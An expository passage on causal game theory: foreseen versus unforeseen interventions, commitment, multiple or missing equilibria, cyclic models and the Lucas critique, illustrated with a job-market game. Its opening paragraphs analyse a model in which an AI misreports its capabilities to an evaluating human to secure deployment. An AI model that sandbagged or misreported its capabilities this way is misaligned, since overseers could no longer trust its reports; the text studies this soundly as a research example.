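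Foxabbott and colleagues model such situations with a set of possible views of the game. Each view consists of an influence diagram and every agent's probabilities over all the views, which allows infinitely many levels of beliefs about beliefs. They extend Nash equilibrium to this setting and prove that one exists under fairly mild conditions, but they argue that it lets agents hold strange expectations. In one such equilibrium, the AI always reports low capabilities and expects the human to deploy at random, even though a rational human in the AI's view of the game would always deploy a system that followed this policy. The definition allows this because it doesn't require the human to act rationally in the AI's view.

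Their alternative, the recursive best response, limits the depth of the agents' beliefs and works up from the lowest level. Suppose the AI believes that the human expects honest reports. The AI then expects the human to deploy only systems that report low capabilities, so it always reports low. The real human foresees this and deploys only when the report is true. Each agent's choice is a best response given its own beliefs.

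The solution depends, however, on the lowest-level belief, which the modeller must supply. Suppose the AI instead believed that the human expected every report to be the opposite of the truth. The imagined human would then deploy only systems that reported high capabilities, so the AI would always report high. The real human would still deploy only honest systems, which would now be the highly capable ones.

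## Interventions that agents foresee and interventions they do not

Hammond and colleagues distinguish between pre-policy and post-policy interventions, which separates a university scheme that the firm knows about from one that it doesn't. Agents know of a pre-policy intervention when they choose their policies, so they can adapt to it. They don't know of a post-policy intervention, or learn of it too late, so their policies stay the same.

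A mechanised game can represent both kinds of intervention. Post-policy interventions, which agents do not foresee, act on object-level variables. For example, we can send a worker to university in secret by cutting the arrows into the education node and setting it to "university". The agents' decision rules stay the same, so the rational outcomes do too. Pre-policy interventions, which agents do foresee, act on mechanism variables. We replace the worker's decision rule, or a probability or payoff table, and every decision rule with an arrow from that mechanism can change in response.

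In practice, we handle a post-policy intervention by solving the original game and then altering it, and a pre-policy intervention by altering the game and then solving it. Let R(I) be the set of rational outcomes under an intervention I. The answer to a question about the probability of x is then the set

{ P(x | do(I)) under π, for every π in R(I) }

If I is entirely post-policy, R(I) is the set of rational outcomes of the original game, of which there may be several.

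The distinction depends on what agents know, not the order of play. In the job market game, the worker always acts before the firm. If the firm never hears of a state order sending workers to university, the intervention is post-policy, even if the state gave the order years before the firm wrote its hiring rule. If the firm foresees an order that the state has not yet given, the intervention is pre-policy.

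### A secret mandate

Suppose the state sends every worker to university without the firm's knowledge. Let a be the chance that the firm hires a graduate. The intervention cuts the arrow from temperament to education, so half of the graduates are hard-working, as in the whole population. Hard workers get 5a − 1 and lazy ones get 5a − 2, which gives an expected payoff of

½(5a − 1) + ½(5a − 2) = 5a − 3/2

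The value of a depends on which equilibrium the worker and the firm were in:

| Equilibrium | Chance that the firm hires a graduate | Worker's payoff without the mandate | Worker's payoff with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody studies | Anything from 0 to 1 | 5 | −3/2 to 7/2 |
| Some study | 1 | 4 | 7/2 |
| Everybody studies | 1 | 7/2 | 7/2 |

The answer is therefore the whole interval from −3/2 to 7/2. Hammond and colleagues give only the end points, in both the preprint and the journal version, but every value in between is also consistent with equilibrium. For example, if nobody studies and the firm plans to hire half of any graduates, the worker's expected payoff under the mandate is 1.

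The firm can also lose from the mandate. Its payoff is a − 1/2 with the mandate and 1/2 in every equilibrium without it. In the worst case, the firm rejects every graduate it meets, although they are average workers whom it would have profited from hiring.

Workers who choose to study are a poor guide to the mandate's effect. In the equilibrium where some workers study, those who do get 4, because all of them are hard-working. A worker whom the state requires to study gets 7/2 on average, because this worker may be lazy.

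### A public lottery

Now suppose the state decides by lottery which half of all workers attend university, and the firm knows this. We replace the worker's decision rule with the rule "attend with probability 1/2, regardless of temperament" and let the firm choose a best response to this new rule.

The lottery makes education uninformative, so the firm hires everyone. Each worker gets 5 from the job, and half of them pay an average cost of 3/2 for studying:

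5 − ½ × 3/2 = 17/4

This is the only possible answer, because the firm meets both graduates and non-graduates and strictly prefers to hire both.

The secret mandate and the public lottery differ both in the policy and in whether the firm knows about it, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the firm's knowledge. To isolate it, we can work out the other two cases. If the state announces the mandate, the firm knows that graduates are average workers and hires them all, so the worker gets 7/2. If the state keeps the lottery secret, the firm follows its old rule, and the worker's expected payoff is 5(a + b)/2 − 3/4, where b is the chance that the firm hires a non-graduate. This payoff ranges from 7/4 to 17/4 over the equilibria.

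| Worker's expected payoff | Firm doesn't know | Firm knows |
|---|---|---|
| State sends everyone | −3/2 to 7/2 | 7/2 |
| State sends half by lottery | 7/4 to 17/4 | 17/4 |

In both rows, telling the firm about the mandate gives workers the best result possible under secrecy. This depends on the firm wanting to hire an average worker. If only a quarter of workers were hard-working, one equilibrium would have all hard workers and 2/3 of lazy ones study, and the firm hire 2/5 of graduates and nobody else. The average cost of studying would be 7/4, so a secret mandate would give workers an average of 5 × 2/5 − 7/4 = 1/4. If the state announced the mandate, the firm would know that only a quarter of graduates were hard-working and would reject them all, leaving workers with an average of −7/4.

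### Imposing a policy and observing it

In no equilibrium do workers go to university with probability 1/2 whatever their temperament, so conditioning on this lottery policy gives an empty set of answers to the lottery question. If workers followed the policy, the firm would hire everyone, and a worker who knew this would skip university and get 5 instead of 17/4. Imposing the policy, rather than conditioning on it, gives an answer of 17/4.

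The difference comes from the worker's rationality relation. When we condition on a policy, we keep this relation and look for rational outcomes that contain the policy, but when we impose the policy, we discard the relation and require only the firm to respond rationally.

Conditioning on a policy and imposing it can give different results even when the policy occurs in an equilibrium. In the equilibrium where some workers study, half of the hard workers go to university and the lazy workers never do. Conditioning on this policy gives the worker an expected payoff of 4, because the firm must hire exactly 4/5 of non-graduates to keep hard workers indifferent about studying. If the state imposes the same policy, hard workers no longer need to be indifferent. Non-graduates are hard-working with probability 1/3, so the firm may hire them with any probability b. The worker's expected payoff is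 then 1 + 15b/4, which ranges from 1 to 19/4.

### When only some agents know

Real interventions are often visible to some agents and hidden from others. A worker may have another job offer that the firm doesn't know about, while the firm has new hiring quotas that it hasn't disclosed to the worker. To cover such cases, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, break interventions down into four primitive operations:

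1. Fix an object-level variable, by giving it a new probability table and, if necessary, new parents.
2. Fix a mechanism variable, by setting its value or replacing the rationality relation behind a decision rule.
3. Add an object-level variable.
4. Remove an object-level variable.

This set of four operations is provably sound and complete. Soundness means that each operation turns the set of probability distributions produced by the game's rational outcomes into another such set, so it counts as a causal intervention. Completeness means that any intervention can be reproduced by a sequence of these operations. The proof of completeness adds all the variables of the new game, removes all those of the old one, and attaches the new rationality relations. Completeness therefore guarantees that every intervention can be described with the four operations, but the description may amount to replacing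 the entire game.

A second theorem shows that, whatever subset of the interventions each agent sees, we can arrange primitive operations in a sequence that includes, for every agent, a stage where the game is exactly as that agent sees it. The construction applies the changes that one agent sees, undoes them, applies those that the next agent sees, and so on. The order matters, since setting a variable to 1 and then to 2 has a different result from the reverse. To answer a question, we work through the sequence, solving the game at each stage and fixing the policies of agents who will see no further changes. The interventions are all pre-policy for an agent who sees every one of them and all post-policy for an agent who sees none.

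Mishra and colleagues illustrate this with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Alice and Bob each cooperate or defect, and their payoffs are years in jail with a minus sign:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| Alice defects | 0, −5 | −2, −2 |

Both defect in the only equilibrium, for a total of four years. Suppose somebody wants to lengthen the total and falsely promises Alice that both prisoners will go free if both cooperate. The sequence is:

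1. Change the payoffs for mutual cooperation from −1 to 0.
2. Solve this game, considering only policies without randomisation. It has two equilibria, one in which both cooperate and one in which both defect. Alice follows her part of one of them, and we fix her policy.
3. Restore the original payoffs.
4. Solve the game again for Bob, who defects whatever Alice does.

If Alice is equally likely to follow either equilibrium, the expected total is ½ × 5 + ½ × 4 = 4.5 years, so the promise of freedom adds half a year.

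This result relies on a tie. If Alice believes the promise and expects Bob to cooperate, she gets 0 whether she cooperates or defects. If he defects, she loses 3 by cooperating. She has no reason to cooperate, and a slightly stricter rationality relation would rule out cooperation.

The paper also describes a version in which the promise is genuine but hidden from Bob, and gives the same figure for it. In this version, Bob first chooses his policy in the original game, and we fix it at "defect". If Alice then responds to that policy, as the procedure requires, she defects too. She might cooperate only if she believed that Bob had also heard the promise. An ordered sequence of changes can represent what each agent sees, but representing mistaken beliefs about what others see requires a richer model, such as the nested beliefs of Foxabbott and colleagues.

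Some interventions have the same effect no matter which agents know about them. If each prisoner gets three years for mutual defection instead of two, defecting is still the best response to either choice by the other, so the total rises to six years whether or not the prisoners know. An intervention's visibility matters only when knowing about it would change some agent's choice of policy.

### Changing which policies depend on each other

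An intervention on an object-level variable can also change the arrows between mechanisms if agents know about the intervention. For example, if the firm knows that the state sends everyone to university, the worker's decision rule no longer affects anything the firm cares about, so the arrow from that rule to the hiring rule disappears.

Hiding education from the firm has the same effect on the arrow, and workers would prefer the outcome. The firm would have to treat all applicants alike, so it would hire everyone, and nobody would have a reason to study. The worker would get 5 and the firm 1/2, and neither gets more than that in any equilibrium of the original game.

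Mishra and colleagues suggest measuring how robust such a dependence is by the smallest number of object-level variables one must intervene on to break it. In the job market, intervening on one variable is enough. They call an intervention "incentive invariant" if it leaves all the arrows between mechanisms in place. A designer might want this property when revealing or hiding information, but hiding education lacks it.

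A designer may also have a numerical target, such as making a worker's chance of a job at least as high in every equilibrium of the new game as in any equilibrium of the old one. Leaving the game unchanged does not meet this target, because the worker is certain of a job in some equilibria but has a chance of only 1/4 + 3/4 × 4/5 = 17/20 when only some workers study. Making everyone hard-working would meet it, because the firm would then hire every worker in every equilibrium. Mishra and colleagues concede that governments can rarely change people's temperaments, although they can change payoffs through taxes and rewards.

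### Commitment

An agent can also intervene on its own policy by committing to it. The agent can then no longer choose a best response later, but it may gain if the other agents know about the commitment and adapt. In a mechanised game, we model this by fixing the agent's decision rule and letting the other agents respond.

Mishra and colleagues use an example from Letchford and Conitzer. A leader chooses top or bottom and a follower chooses left or right, neither seeing the other's move:

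| Leader, follower | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Playing top gives the leader 1 more than playing bottom, whatever the follower does. The follower expects top and chooses left, so the only equilibrium gives the leader 2 and the follower 1. If the leader visibly commits to bottom, the follower chooses right, and the leader gets 3 and the follower 2.

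The leader can do better still by committing to a random choice. Let p be the probability that it plays top. The follower's expected payoff is p from left and 2(1 − p) from right, so it chooses right if p is below 2/3. The leader then expects 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, which is 3.5 when p = 1/2 and approaches 11/3 as p approaches 2/3.

Mishra and colleagues give p = 2/3 as the optimal commitment, with a payoff of 11/3 for the leader. But the follower is indifferent at that point, and if it chose left, the leader would get only 5/3, so a cautious leader should keep p slightly below 2/3. The follower's payoff is then about 2/3, less than the 1 it would get if the leader made no commitment. Committing to bottom for certain would leave both players better off than no commitment.

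The leader gains from committing only if the follower knows about the commitment. A secret commitment to bottom is a post-policy intervention, so the follower still chooses left, and the leader gets 1 instead of the 2 from playing top. The paper mistakenly gives 2 as the payoff from the secret commitment.

Commitment would also help the firm in the job market. Suppose it publicly commits to hiring every graduate and slightly more than 3/5 of non-graduates. Hard workers get 4 with a degree and little more than 3 without one, so they study. Lazy workers get 3 with a degree and slightly more without one, so they don't. The firm's expected payoff is close to

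½ × 3 − ½ × 3/5 × 2 = 9/10

compared with 1/2 in every equilibrium. The firm needs a commitment because all non-graduates are now lazy, and once it knew this it would prefer to reject them. It acts after the worker, but it can still lead by making its policy known beforehand.

### Steering a group of learning agents through one member

A visible change to one agent's policy can also determine which of several equilibria a group reaches. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to groups of AI agents that learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. Guiding every agent in a large group may be impractical, so the researchers guide one and rely on the others to adapt.

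They give the example of two logistics companies that share a warehouse. Each company's robots can concentrate on saving space or on speed:

| Company A, company B | B saves space | B prioritises speed |
|---|---|---|
| A saves space | 9, 9 | 3, 6 |
| A prioritises speed | 6, 3 | 5, 5 |

Both companies saving space is an equilibrium. Both prioritising speed is also an equilibrium, but it is worse for each of them. If an intervention leads A to save space, B's best response is to do the same. The guidance doesn't have to be completely effective, because saving space is better for B whenever A does so with probability above 2/5.

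The method, called pre-strategy intervention, adapts Hammond and colleagues' pre-policy intervention. It adds a new variable as a parent of the targeted agent's decision. This variable passes on guidance based on the agent's observations and a secondary goal, such as following a convention. Let u be the desired total payoff, including the secondary goal, and let s be the guidance. The aim is to choose s so as to maximise

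P(u | do(s)) = Σ P(u | π) · P(π | do(s))

where the sum runs over policy profiles π. This requires a probability for each profile, whereas Hammond and colleagues only list the possible answers. Liu and colleagues prove that some guidance does not lower the probability of the desired payoff, and that a best choice exists under certain continuity conditions. The first part is a weak guarantee, because giving no guidance at all would satisfy it.

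Liu and colleagues also use the graph of dependencies between policies to argue for targeting one agent. When agents' best policies depend on each other in a loop, agents that learn separately keep disrupting each other's progress. Outside guidance can break the loop, much as the public mandate does in the job market. They therefore predict that this guidance will help separate learners catch up with agents that are trained together.

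They tested the method in two environments, running each experiment five times. In a navigation task, three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding, and the targeted agent earned an extra reward for approaching a particular landmark. The other environment was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their teammates' cards but not their own and can give only a limited number of hints. The targeted agent was rewarded for following a convention that human players use. One convention was to warn a teammate who held a five, because there is only one five of each colour. Another was to discard the newest card the player had received no hint about.

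The results mostly agreed with the prediction. In the navigation task, separate learners with one guided agent did about as well as agents trained together, and in Hanabi they did as well or better. Guiding every agent led to similar scores on the main task, but the agents followed the convention less closely than a single guided agent did. With the extra reward but no guidance module, the agent still followed the convention, but the team did worse at the main task. In a four-player version of Hanabi, guiding one agent also led to higher scores than guiding all or none.

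The advantage was clearest over agents that each had their own neural network. Guided teams often did only about as well as teams that shared one network. Noise in the agents' observations also weakened the effect. Guided teams kept their advantage when the same noise was present in both training and testing. When noise appeared only in testing, they were no better than the shared-network teams at the main task and had no significant advantage in following the convention.

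Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the guidance selected an equilibrium is less certain. They base it on the high and stable convention scores in Hanabi. But the targeted agent was rewarded for following the convention, so its compliance is unsurprising, and the scores don't show whether any agent could have gained by changing its policy. The team's improved results are better evidence that the other agents adapted usefully.

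The choice of which agent to guide may also matter. In a navigation task where one agent moved five times as fast as the other two, guiding a slow agent worked modestly better than guiding the fast one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty was coordination between the two slow agents, and that this became easier when one of them was more predictable. They chose the agent by hand in all their experiments and leave a general rule for choosing it to future work.

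## Causal questions when a game has several equilibria or none

The drug in the medical example has a single average effect, lowering survival from 40% to 25%. A game may have several rational outcomes before a change and several after it, and the model doesn't determine which will occur.

Suppose two players each choose A or B without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. Somebody then publicly raises the payoff for both choosing B to 1.5. The two equilibria remain, so each player's payoff can change in four ways:

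| | Both choose A afterwards (2) | Both choose B afterwards (1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose A before (2) | 0 | −0.5 |
| Both chose B before (1) | +1 | +0.5 |

Raising a payoff can therefore leave both players worse off if it leads them to switch from A to B. Without knowing which equilibrium they play, we can't tell whether the raise helps or hurts them. They are sure to gain if they choose B now, though the size of the gain is uncertain, but the raise can't help them if they choose A now.

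The game also has an equilibrium in which both players randomise. Each chooses A with probability 1/3 before the raise and 3/7 after it, and the expected payoff rises from 2/3 to 6/7. If we include this equilibrium, the change can range from −8/7 to +4/3.

The uncertainty is smaller if the players don't know about the raise. They then keep their policies, so we compare each equilibrium only with the same policies after the raise. The change is 0 if they choose A, +0.5 if they choose B and +2/9 if they randomise, so nobody is worse off.

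### Sets, bounds and claims about every equilibrium

The most cautious answer is to list the results for all rational outcomes, as Hammond and colleagues do. This requires no assumptions beyond the rationality relations, but it does not show which result is most likely.

Observations can rule out some equilibria. Suppose we see a worker go to university in the job market game and ask for the worker's expected payoff. Hammond and colleagues keep only the equilibria in which this observation has a positive probability. That excludes those in which no worker goes to university, so the answer is 7/2 or 4.

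We can also ask whether a claim holds in every rational outcome or only in some. The exact wording matters when the claim compares payoffs before and after a change. In the coordination game, whatever the players do now, some equilibrium after the raise is at least as good for them, because they could both choose A. But not every equilibrium after the raise is guaranteed to be at least as good. The weaker claim may be enough for a designer who can steer the players towards A. If a game has no rational outcomes, any claim about every rational outcome is trivially true.

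Bounds are a shorter way to report the set. Researchers also use bounds with credal networks, which are Bayesian networks whose probabilities are known only to lie within certain sets. But the range between the bounds can include values that no equilibrium produces. For example, the graduate's expected payoff lies between 7/2 and 4, but no equilibrium makes it 15/4.

Bounds on the effect of a change can also be too wide if we calculate the payoff bounds before and after it separately. Leaving randomisation aside, the payoff is between 1 and 2 before the secret raise and between 1.5 and 2 after it. Subtracting these bounds gives an effect between −0.5 and +1, but the true range is 0 to +0.5.

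### Choosing among the equilibria

To get a single number, we need an assumption about which equilibrium occurs. One option is to assign probabilities to the equilibria. Let p be the probability that both players choose A before the public raise and p′ the probability that they do so after it, and suppose that otherwise both choose B. The expected change in each player's payoff is

[2p′ + 1.5(1 − p′)] − [2p + (1 − p)] = 0.5 + 0.5p′ − p

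If both probabilities are 1/2, the players gain 0.25 on average. If the raise lowers the probability of A from 0.9 to 0.6, they lose 0.1. The answer depends on how the raise affects the choice of equilibrium, which is part of what we wanted to find out.

If we treat all equilibria as equally likely, as Hammond and colleagues do in a study of insurance prices, the result depends on how we count them. The job market game has three families of equilibria. If each family has probability 1/3, the worker's expected payoff is about 4.17. But two of the families contain infinitely many equilibria, which differ in how the firm would treat workers it never meets. If we instead weight each family by the range of hiring probabilities it allows, the expected payoff is about 4.44.

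Another option is to tighten the rationality relations so that fewer equilibria qualify. For instance, trembling-hand perfection requires policies to remain sensible when agents occasionally make mistakes. We modify the game so that agents must play every action with at least some small probability, find the equilibria, and let these minimum probabilities shrink to zero. An equilibrium of the original game qualifies if it is the limit of a sequence of these equilibria for at least one pattern of mistakes.

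Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with two warehouse robots. The first moves quickly or slowly, and the second sees this and decides whether to patrol for breakages. The first robot's expected payoff from moving quickly is 2 if the second patrols and 4 if it doesn't, and from moving slowly it is 1 if the second patrols and 2 if it doesn't. Suppose the second robot patrols only when the first moves quickly. The first then gets 2 at either speed, so moving slowly is consistent with subgame perfection. But if the second robot makes the wrong choice with probability ε after a quick move and ε′ after a slow one, moving quickly gives 2 + 2ε and moving slowly gives 2 − ε′, so only moving quickly is trembling-hand perfect.

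This refinement rules out neither A nor B in the coordination game, because a player who expects the other to choose B still prefers B as long as the chance of a mistake is below 1/3. It also doesn't remove the job market equilibria in which everybody studies, because the firm can still reject non-graduates if lazy workers skip university by mistake more than twice as often as hard-working ones.

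We could go further and assume that players always reach the equilibrium that is best for both. They would then choose A before and after the raise, so the raise's effect would be 0. Hammond and colleagues say that rationality relations can represent any set of policy profiles as the rational outcomes. But each relation describes one agent's response to the others, so to rule out the outcome where both players choose B, we must stop at least one player from responding to B with B. If somebody then forced the other player to choose B, the model would wrongly predict that the player we restricted would choose something else.

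The most informative option is to model how the players arrive at an equilibrium. Suppose members of a large population meet in random pairs and gradually switch to whichever choice currently pays more. A pays more if over 1/3 of the population chooses it, and the public raise increases this threshold to 3/7. The effect of the raise then depends on how many people chose A at the start:

| Initial share choosing A | Without the raise | With the raise | Change in payoff |
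|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Everyone ends up at B | Everyone ends up at B | +0.5 |
| Between 1/3 and 3/7 | Everyone ends up at A | Everyone ends up at B | −0.5 |
| Above 3/7 | Everyone ends up at A | Everyone ends up at A | 0 |

A gain of 1 never occurs, because the raise can't move anyone from B to A. With such a model, we can also study interventions that change only which equilibrium occurs. If 30% of people choose A, persuading another 5% to join them eventually moves everyone to A and raises the payoff from 1 to 2. These precise answers require evidence about the starting point and about how people adjust. A different learning rule could have different thresholds.

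### Games without an equilibrium

A game may also have no rational outcome, and then a causal question about it has no answer. So far agents have used behavioural policies, randomising separately at each decision. An equilibrium in these policies always exists if every agent has sufficient recall, so that we can solve its decisions one at a time. If an agent forgets too much for this, there may be no such equilibrium.

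Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, give an example based on matching pennies. Alice chooses heads or tails. Bob submits a choice in advance and has to confirm it on the day, but by then he has forgotten what he submitted. If his two choices differ, he loses. Suppose that otherwise he wins if his choice matches Alice's.

Let x be the probability that Alice chooses heads, and let p and q be the probabilities that Bob chooses heads in advance and on the day. Bob wins with probability

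pqx + (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − x)

Bob's best response is to choose heads both times if x is above 1/2 and tails both times if x is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2 these two policies are equally good, and any randomisation is worse because his two choices might differ. Bob therefore never randomises in a best response. But if he always chooses heads, Alice chooses tails, and Bob would then do better to switch to tails. The same problem arises if he always chooses tails, so there is no equilibrium.

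The usual proof that equilibria exist fails here because it requires any mixture of two best responses to be a best response too. Bob can't mix "always heads" with "always tails" by tossing a coin at each decision, because his choices would then differ half the time.

An intervention can create or remove this problem. If Bob could remember his first choice, the game would have an equilibrium. Making him forget removes it, so we can't compute the effect of that intervention. If somebody then publicly fixed his first choice at heads, there would again be an equilibrium, in which Alice chooses tails and Bob loses. Fox and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can determine, for all games with forgetful agents, whether an equilibrium in behavioural policies exists.

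One remedy is to let agents use mixed policies, where an agent randomises once, at the start, over complete deterministic plans. For example, Bob can toss a coin to decide between "heads both times" and "tails both times". If Alice also chooses heads half the time, Bob wins with probability 1/2 and neither can do better. Every game with finitely many variables and actions has an equilibrium in mixed policies.

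But this remedy changes the causal model by adding a variable for the initial coin toss, with arrows into all of Bob's decisions. So Bob must remember the result of the toss even though he can't remember his own choice. This assumption is more natural if "Bob" is a team whose members agree on a plan and then lose contact. A mixed policy can also take far more numbers to describe than a behavioural one, because the number of complete plans grows so quickly.

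Mixed policies can also be worse than behavioural ones if an agent doesn't know whether it has already made a decision. Fox and colleagues discuss a well-known example in which a driver passes two identical exits and can't tell which one is ahead. Taking the first exit gives 0, taking the second gives 4, and taking neither gives 1. A plan chosen in advance must be to exit at both or at neither, so no mixed policy gives more than 1. But if the driver exits with probability e at each junction, the expected payoff is

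4e(1 − e) + (1 − e)² = 1 + 2e − 3e²

This reaches 4/3 when e = 1/3. Such a driver can therefore have a better option than an equilibrium in mixed policies, but we have excluded it by not allowing randomisation on the road. Fox and colleagues also describe "behavioural mixtures", which allow both kinds of randomisation.

Another remedy is a correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a policy for each agent from a known distribution and recommends it to that agent, and no agent can gain by deviating from the recommendation. Correlated equilibria always exist too, because every equilibrium in mixed policies is one. But there are often more of them than mixed equilibria. In the coordination game, the payoff before the raise could then be any number between 2/3 and 2.

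The timing of the recommendations also matters. Fox and colleagues consider a version of the job market in which Alice is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy and can send Bob one of two signals, neither of which directly affects her payoff. Bob gets 10 for hiring a hard worker, 0 for hiring a lazy one and 6 for hiring nobody. Alice gets 4 from the job if she is hard-working and 6 if she is lazy. If the mediator gives Alice her whole policy at the start, Bob never hires her in any correlated equilibrium, so Alice gets 0 and Bob gets 6.

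The mediator could instead wait until Alice knows her temperament, then pick one of the signals at random and reveal it to her only if she is hard-working. It tells Bob to hire Alice if she sends that signal. A hard-working Alice always does so, while a lazy one has to guess and is right half the time. If Alice sends the right signal, she is therefore hard-working with probability 2/3, so hiring her is worth 20/3 to Bob on average, more than the 6 he gets from rejecting her. Alice's expected payoff rises to 3.5 and Bob's to 6.5. The mediator must be able to tell whether Alice is hard-working, since a lazy Alice would lie to learn the signal.

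### Causal models with loops

The same difficulties arise without any agents when causes form a loop, as when price and demand affect each other. Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021) give a two-variable example in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*. The equations x = y and y = x have infinitely many solutions, while x = y + 1 and y = x have none.

An intervention can turn a model with one solution into a model with many or none. Suppose x = zy + 1 and y = x, where z measures the strength of the feedback. If z is 1/2, the only solution is x = y = 2. If an intervention sets z to 1, the equations require x to equal x + 1, which is impossible. The intervention therefore has no well-defined effect, even though the original model has a unique solution.

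Bongers and colleagues identify a class of "simple" models that avoid these problems. In a simple model, every subset of the variables has exactly one solution when the others are held fixed. Questions about predictions, interventions and counterfactuals therefore have unique answers, even if the model has loops. The Prisoner's Dilemma has a similar property, since each prisoner defects whatever the other does. But most games don't, because agents are often indifferent between actions or want to match each other's choices.

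### Estimating effects from data

Economists face this problem when they estimate games from data. *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria* (Tamer, 2003) studies a statistical model of a game in which two players each make a discrete choice. Tamer distinguishes incomplete models, which allow more than one outcome in some circumstances, from incoherent models, which are logically inconsistent. Economists had often avoided the problem by adding assumptions that left only one outcome.

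To see what we can learn without such assumptions, suppose two firms decide which markets to enter, and ignore randomisation. In 30% of markets only firm 1 could make a profit, and in 20% only firm 2 could. Both could profit together in 10%, and neither could in 15%. The remaining 25% could support either firm but not both, so they have two equilibria. Firm 1 therefore enters between 40% and 65% of markets.

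If the government bans firm 2, firm 1 enters every market where it could profit alone, which is 65% of them. The ban increases firm 1's presence by between 0 and 25 percentage points, depending on which equilibria the firms were in before. If we observe that firm 1 was present in 50% of markets before the ban, the increase is 15 points. The share of markets with at least one firm falls from 85% to 65% whichever equilibria the firms were in, so we don't need such data to work out the effect on customers.

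In practice, economists don't know these percentages and have to estimate the firms' profits as well. They can reject any estimate if the range it implies for firm 1's presence excludes the observed figure. Several estimates may remain, so the data narrow the possible effects without reducing them to one number. Economists call this partial identification.

Data on past choices help less if a policy creates new situations with several equilibria. A subsidy might make either firm profitable in markets that neither had entered. The data show which firm entered the old markets, but the firms may divide the new ones differently.

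### Are the answers too wide to use?

The range runs from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 1 because the payoffs alone don't determine the result. A policymaker might find a range that wide useless, but an analyst who reports only the average gain of 0.25 adds an assumption about how players choose between equilibria that the policymaker may not know about.

A wide range can still support a decision. In the coordination game without randomisation, the worst possible payoff is 1.5 with the raise and 1 without it. Making the raise could leave each player 0.5 worse off than not making it, while not making it could leave each player 1 worse off than making it. A cautious policymaker who knows nothing about current play therefore has reason to make the raise. A policymaker who knows that both players already choose A has no such reason, because the raise can then only leave their payoffs unchanged or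 lower them.

Sometimes the direction of an effect is clear although its size is very uncertain. The secret university mandate changes the worker's payoff by between −13/2 and 0, so it never benefits the worker on average. Allowing for several outcomes can also improve estimates. Tamer found that an estimator that used the multiplicity was more precise than existing methods with the same amount of data.

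The objection is stronger when a decision depends on the size of the effect. If the mandate benefited society by 3 per worker, the range from −13/2 to 0 wouldn't show whether it was worthwhile. We would need to know how the firm would treat graduates, and in the equilibria where nobody studies, we couldn't learn that from any data on its past hiring.

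## Predicting the effect of a policy when people adapt to it

Governments usually predict the effect of a new policy from data gathered under the old one. For example, they might estimate how much of an extra dollar of income households spend, then use that figure to predict the effect of a tax cut. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that such predictions are unreliable in principle, because households' spending decisions depend on the policy they live under. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

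### Lucas's argument

The models that Lucas criticised describe the economy with an equation of the form

y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ, ε_t)

Here y is the state of the economy, x is policy, ε is a random shock and θ is a set of fixed numbers that economists estimate from past data. To evaluate a policy, they insert a future path for x and simulate the result. This works only if F and θ stay the same whichever path the government chooses. Lucas denies that they do, on three premises:

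1. F and θ summarise the decision rules of households and firms, such as how much to spend or invest.
2. People choose these rules to suit their circumstances, including what they expect to happen to prices, taxes and incomes.
3. A new policy changes what they have reason to expect.

A new policy therefore changes θ. More data from the old policy wouldn't help economists predict the new policy's effect, since the problem remains even if they know the old θ exactly. A good forecasting record doesn't show that they can predict it either, because the old relation holds and gives accurate forecasts as long as policy stays the same.

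Lucas's clearest example is consumption. Suppose a consumer spends whatever constant annual income would be worth as much as the income they expect. They can't observe this "permanent" income, so they estimate it from past income. An economist would then find that their spending follows

c_t = (1 − β)y_t + β(1 − λ)(y_t + λy_{t−1} + λ²y_{t−2} + …)

where β is the value today of a dollar next year, and λ reflects how temporary changes in income have been in the past. Take β = 0.95 and λ = 0.6. If income rises by $100, the equation predicts that spending will rise by $43 in the first year. But if the government announces that the extra $100 will come every year, the consumer spends all of it from the start. If it announces a single payment, the consumer spends only $5 of it in the first year. The equation gives $43 in both cases because past changes in income were a mixture of the two.

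The error can be large. Economists had estimated the effect of an investment tax credit by treating it as permanent. But governments use such credits to bring investment forward, which works only if firms expect the credit to end. Lucas considers a credit that is absent for five years on average and then available for one. With a 14% cost of capital and 15% depreciation, introducing it raises the capital stock firms want by about 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit would. He notes that the ratio would probably be somewhat smaller if firms took longer than a year to adjust.

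His most famous example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for output and employment to be high when inflation is high. Suppose firms produce more when they mistake a general rise in prices for a rise in the price of their own product. Output then exceeds its trend by

s × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

If s is 1/2 and inflation averages 2%, output is 1% above trend in a year of 4% inflation. This gain would vanish once firms expected 4%, so a government would be wrong to conclude that it could gain 1% permanently by keeping inflation at 4%.

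Lucas instead describes policy as a rule, x_t = G(y_t, ρ, η_t), where ρ stands for the rule's settings and η for random departures from it. Economists then have to estimate how θ varies with ρ. This requires data collected under several rules, and people must understand the rule they are under. Lucas therefore thought economists could compare announced rules but could not predict the effects of a series of unexplained decisions.

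### The same error in the job market

In causal game terms, the mistake is using post-policy data, where agents' decision rules stay fixed, to answer a pre-policy question, where agents can change those rules.

In the job market equilibrium where some workers study, the firm hires all graduates and 4/5 of non-graduates. A degree therefore raises a worker's chance of a job by 1/5. This is a genuine causal effect. The firm sees nothing about workers except their education, so a secret randomised trial would also give 1/5. Now suppose the state decides by lottery which half of workers go to university:

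| | Effect of a degree on the chance of a job | Share of workers hired |
|---|---|---|
| Before the lottery | 1/5 | 85% |
| Secret lottery | 1/5 | 90% |
| Public lottery | 0 | 100% |

An analyst who relied on the old data would predict 90%, which is correct only if the lottery is secret. If the firm knows about the lottery, it ignores degrees and hires everyone.

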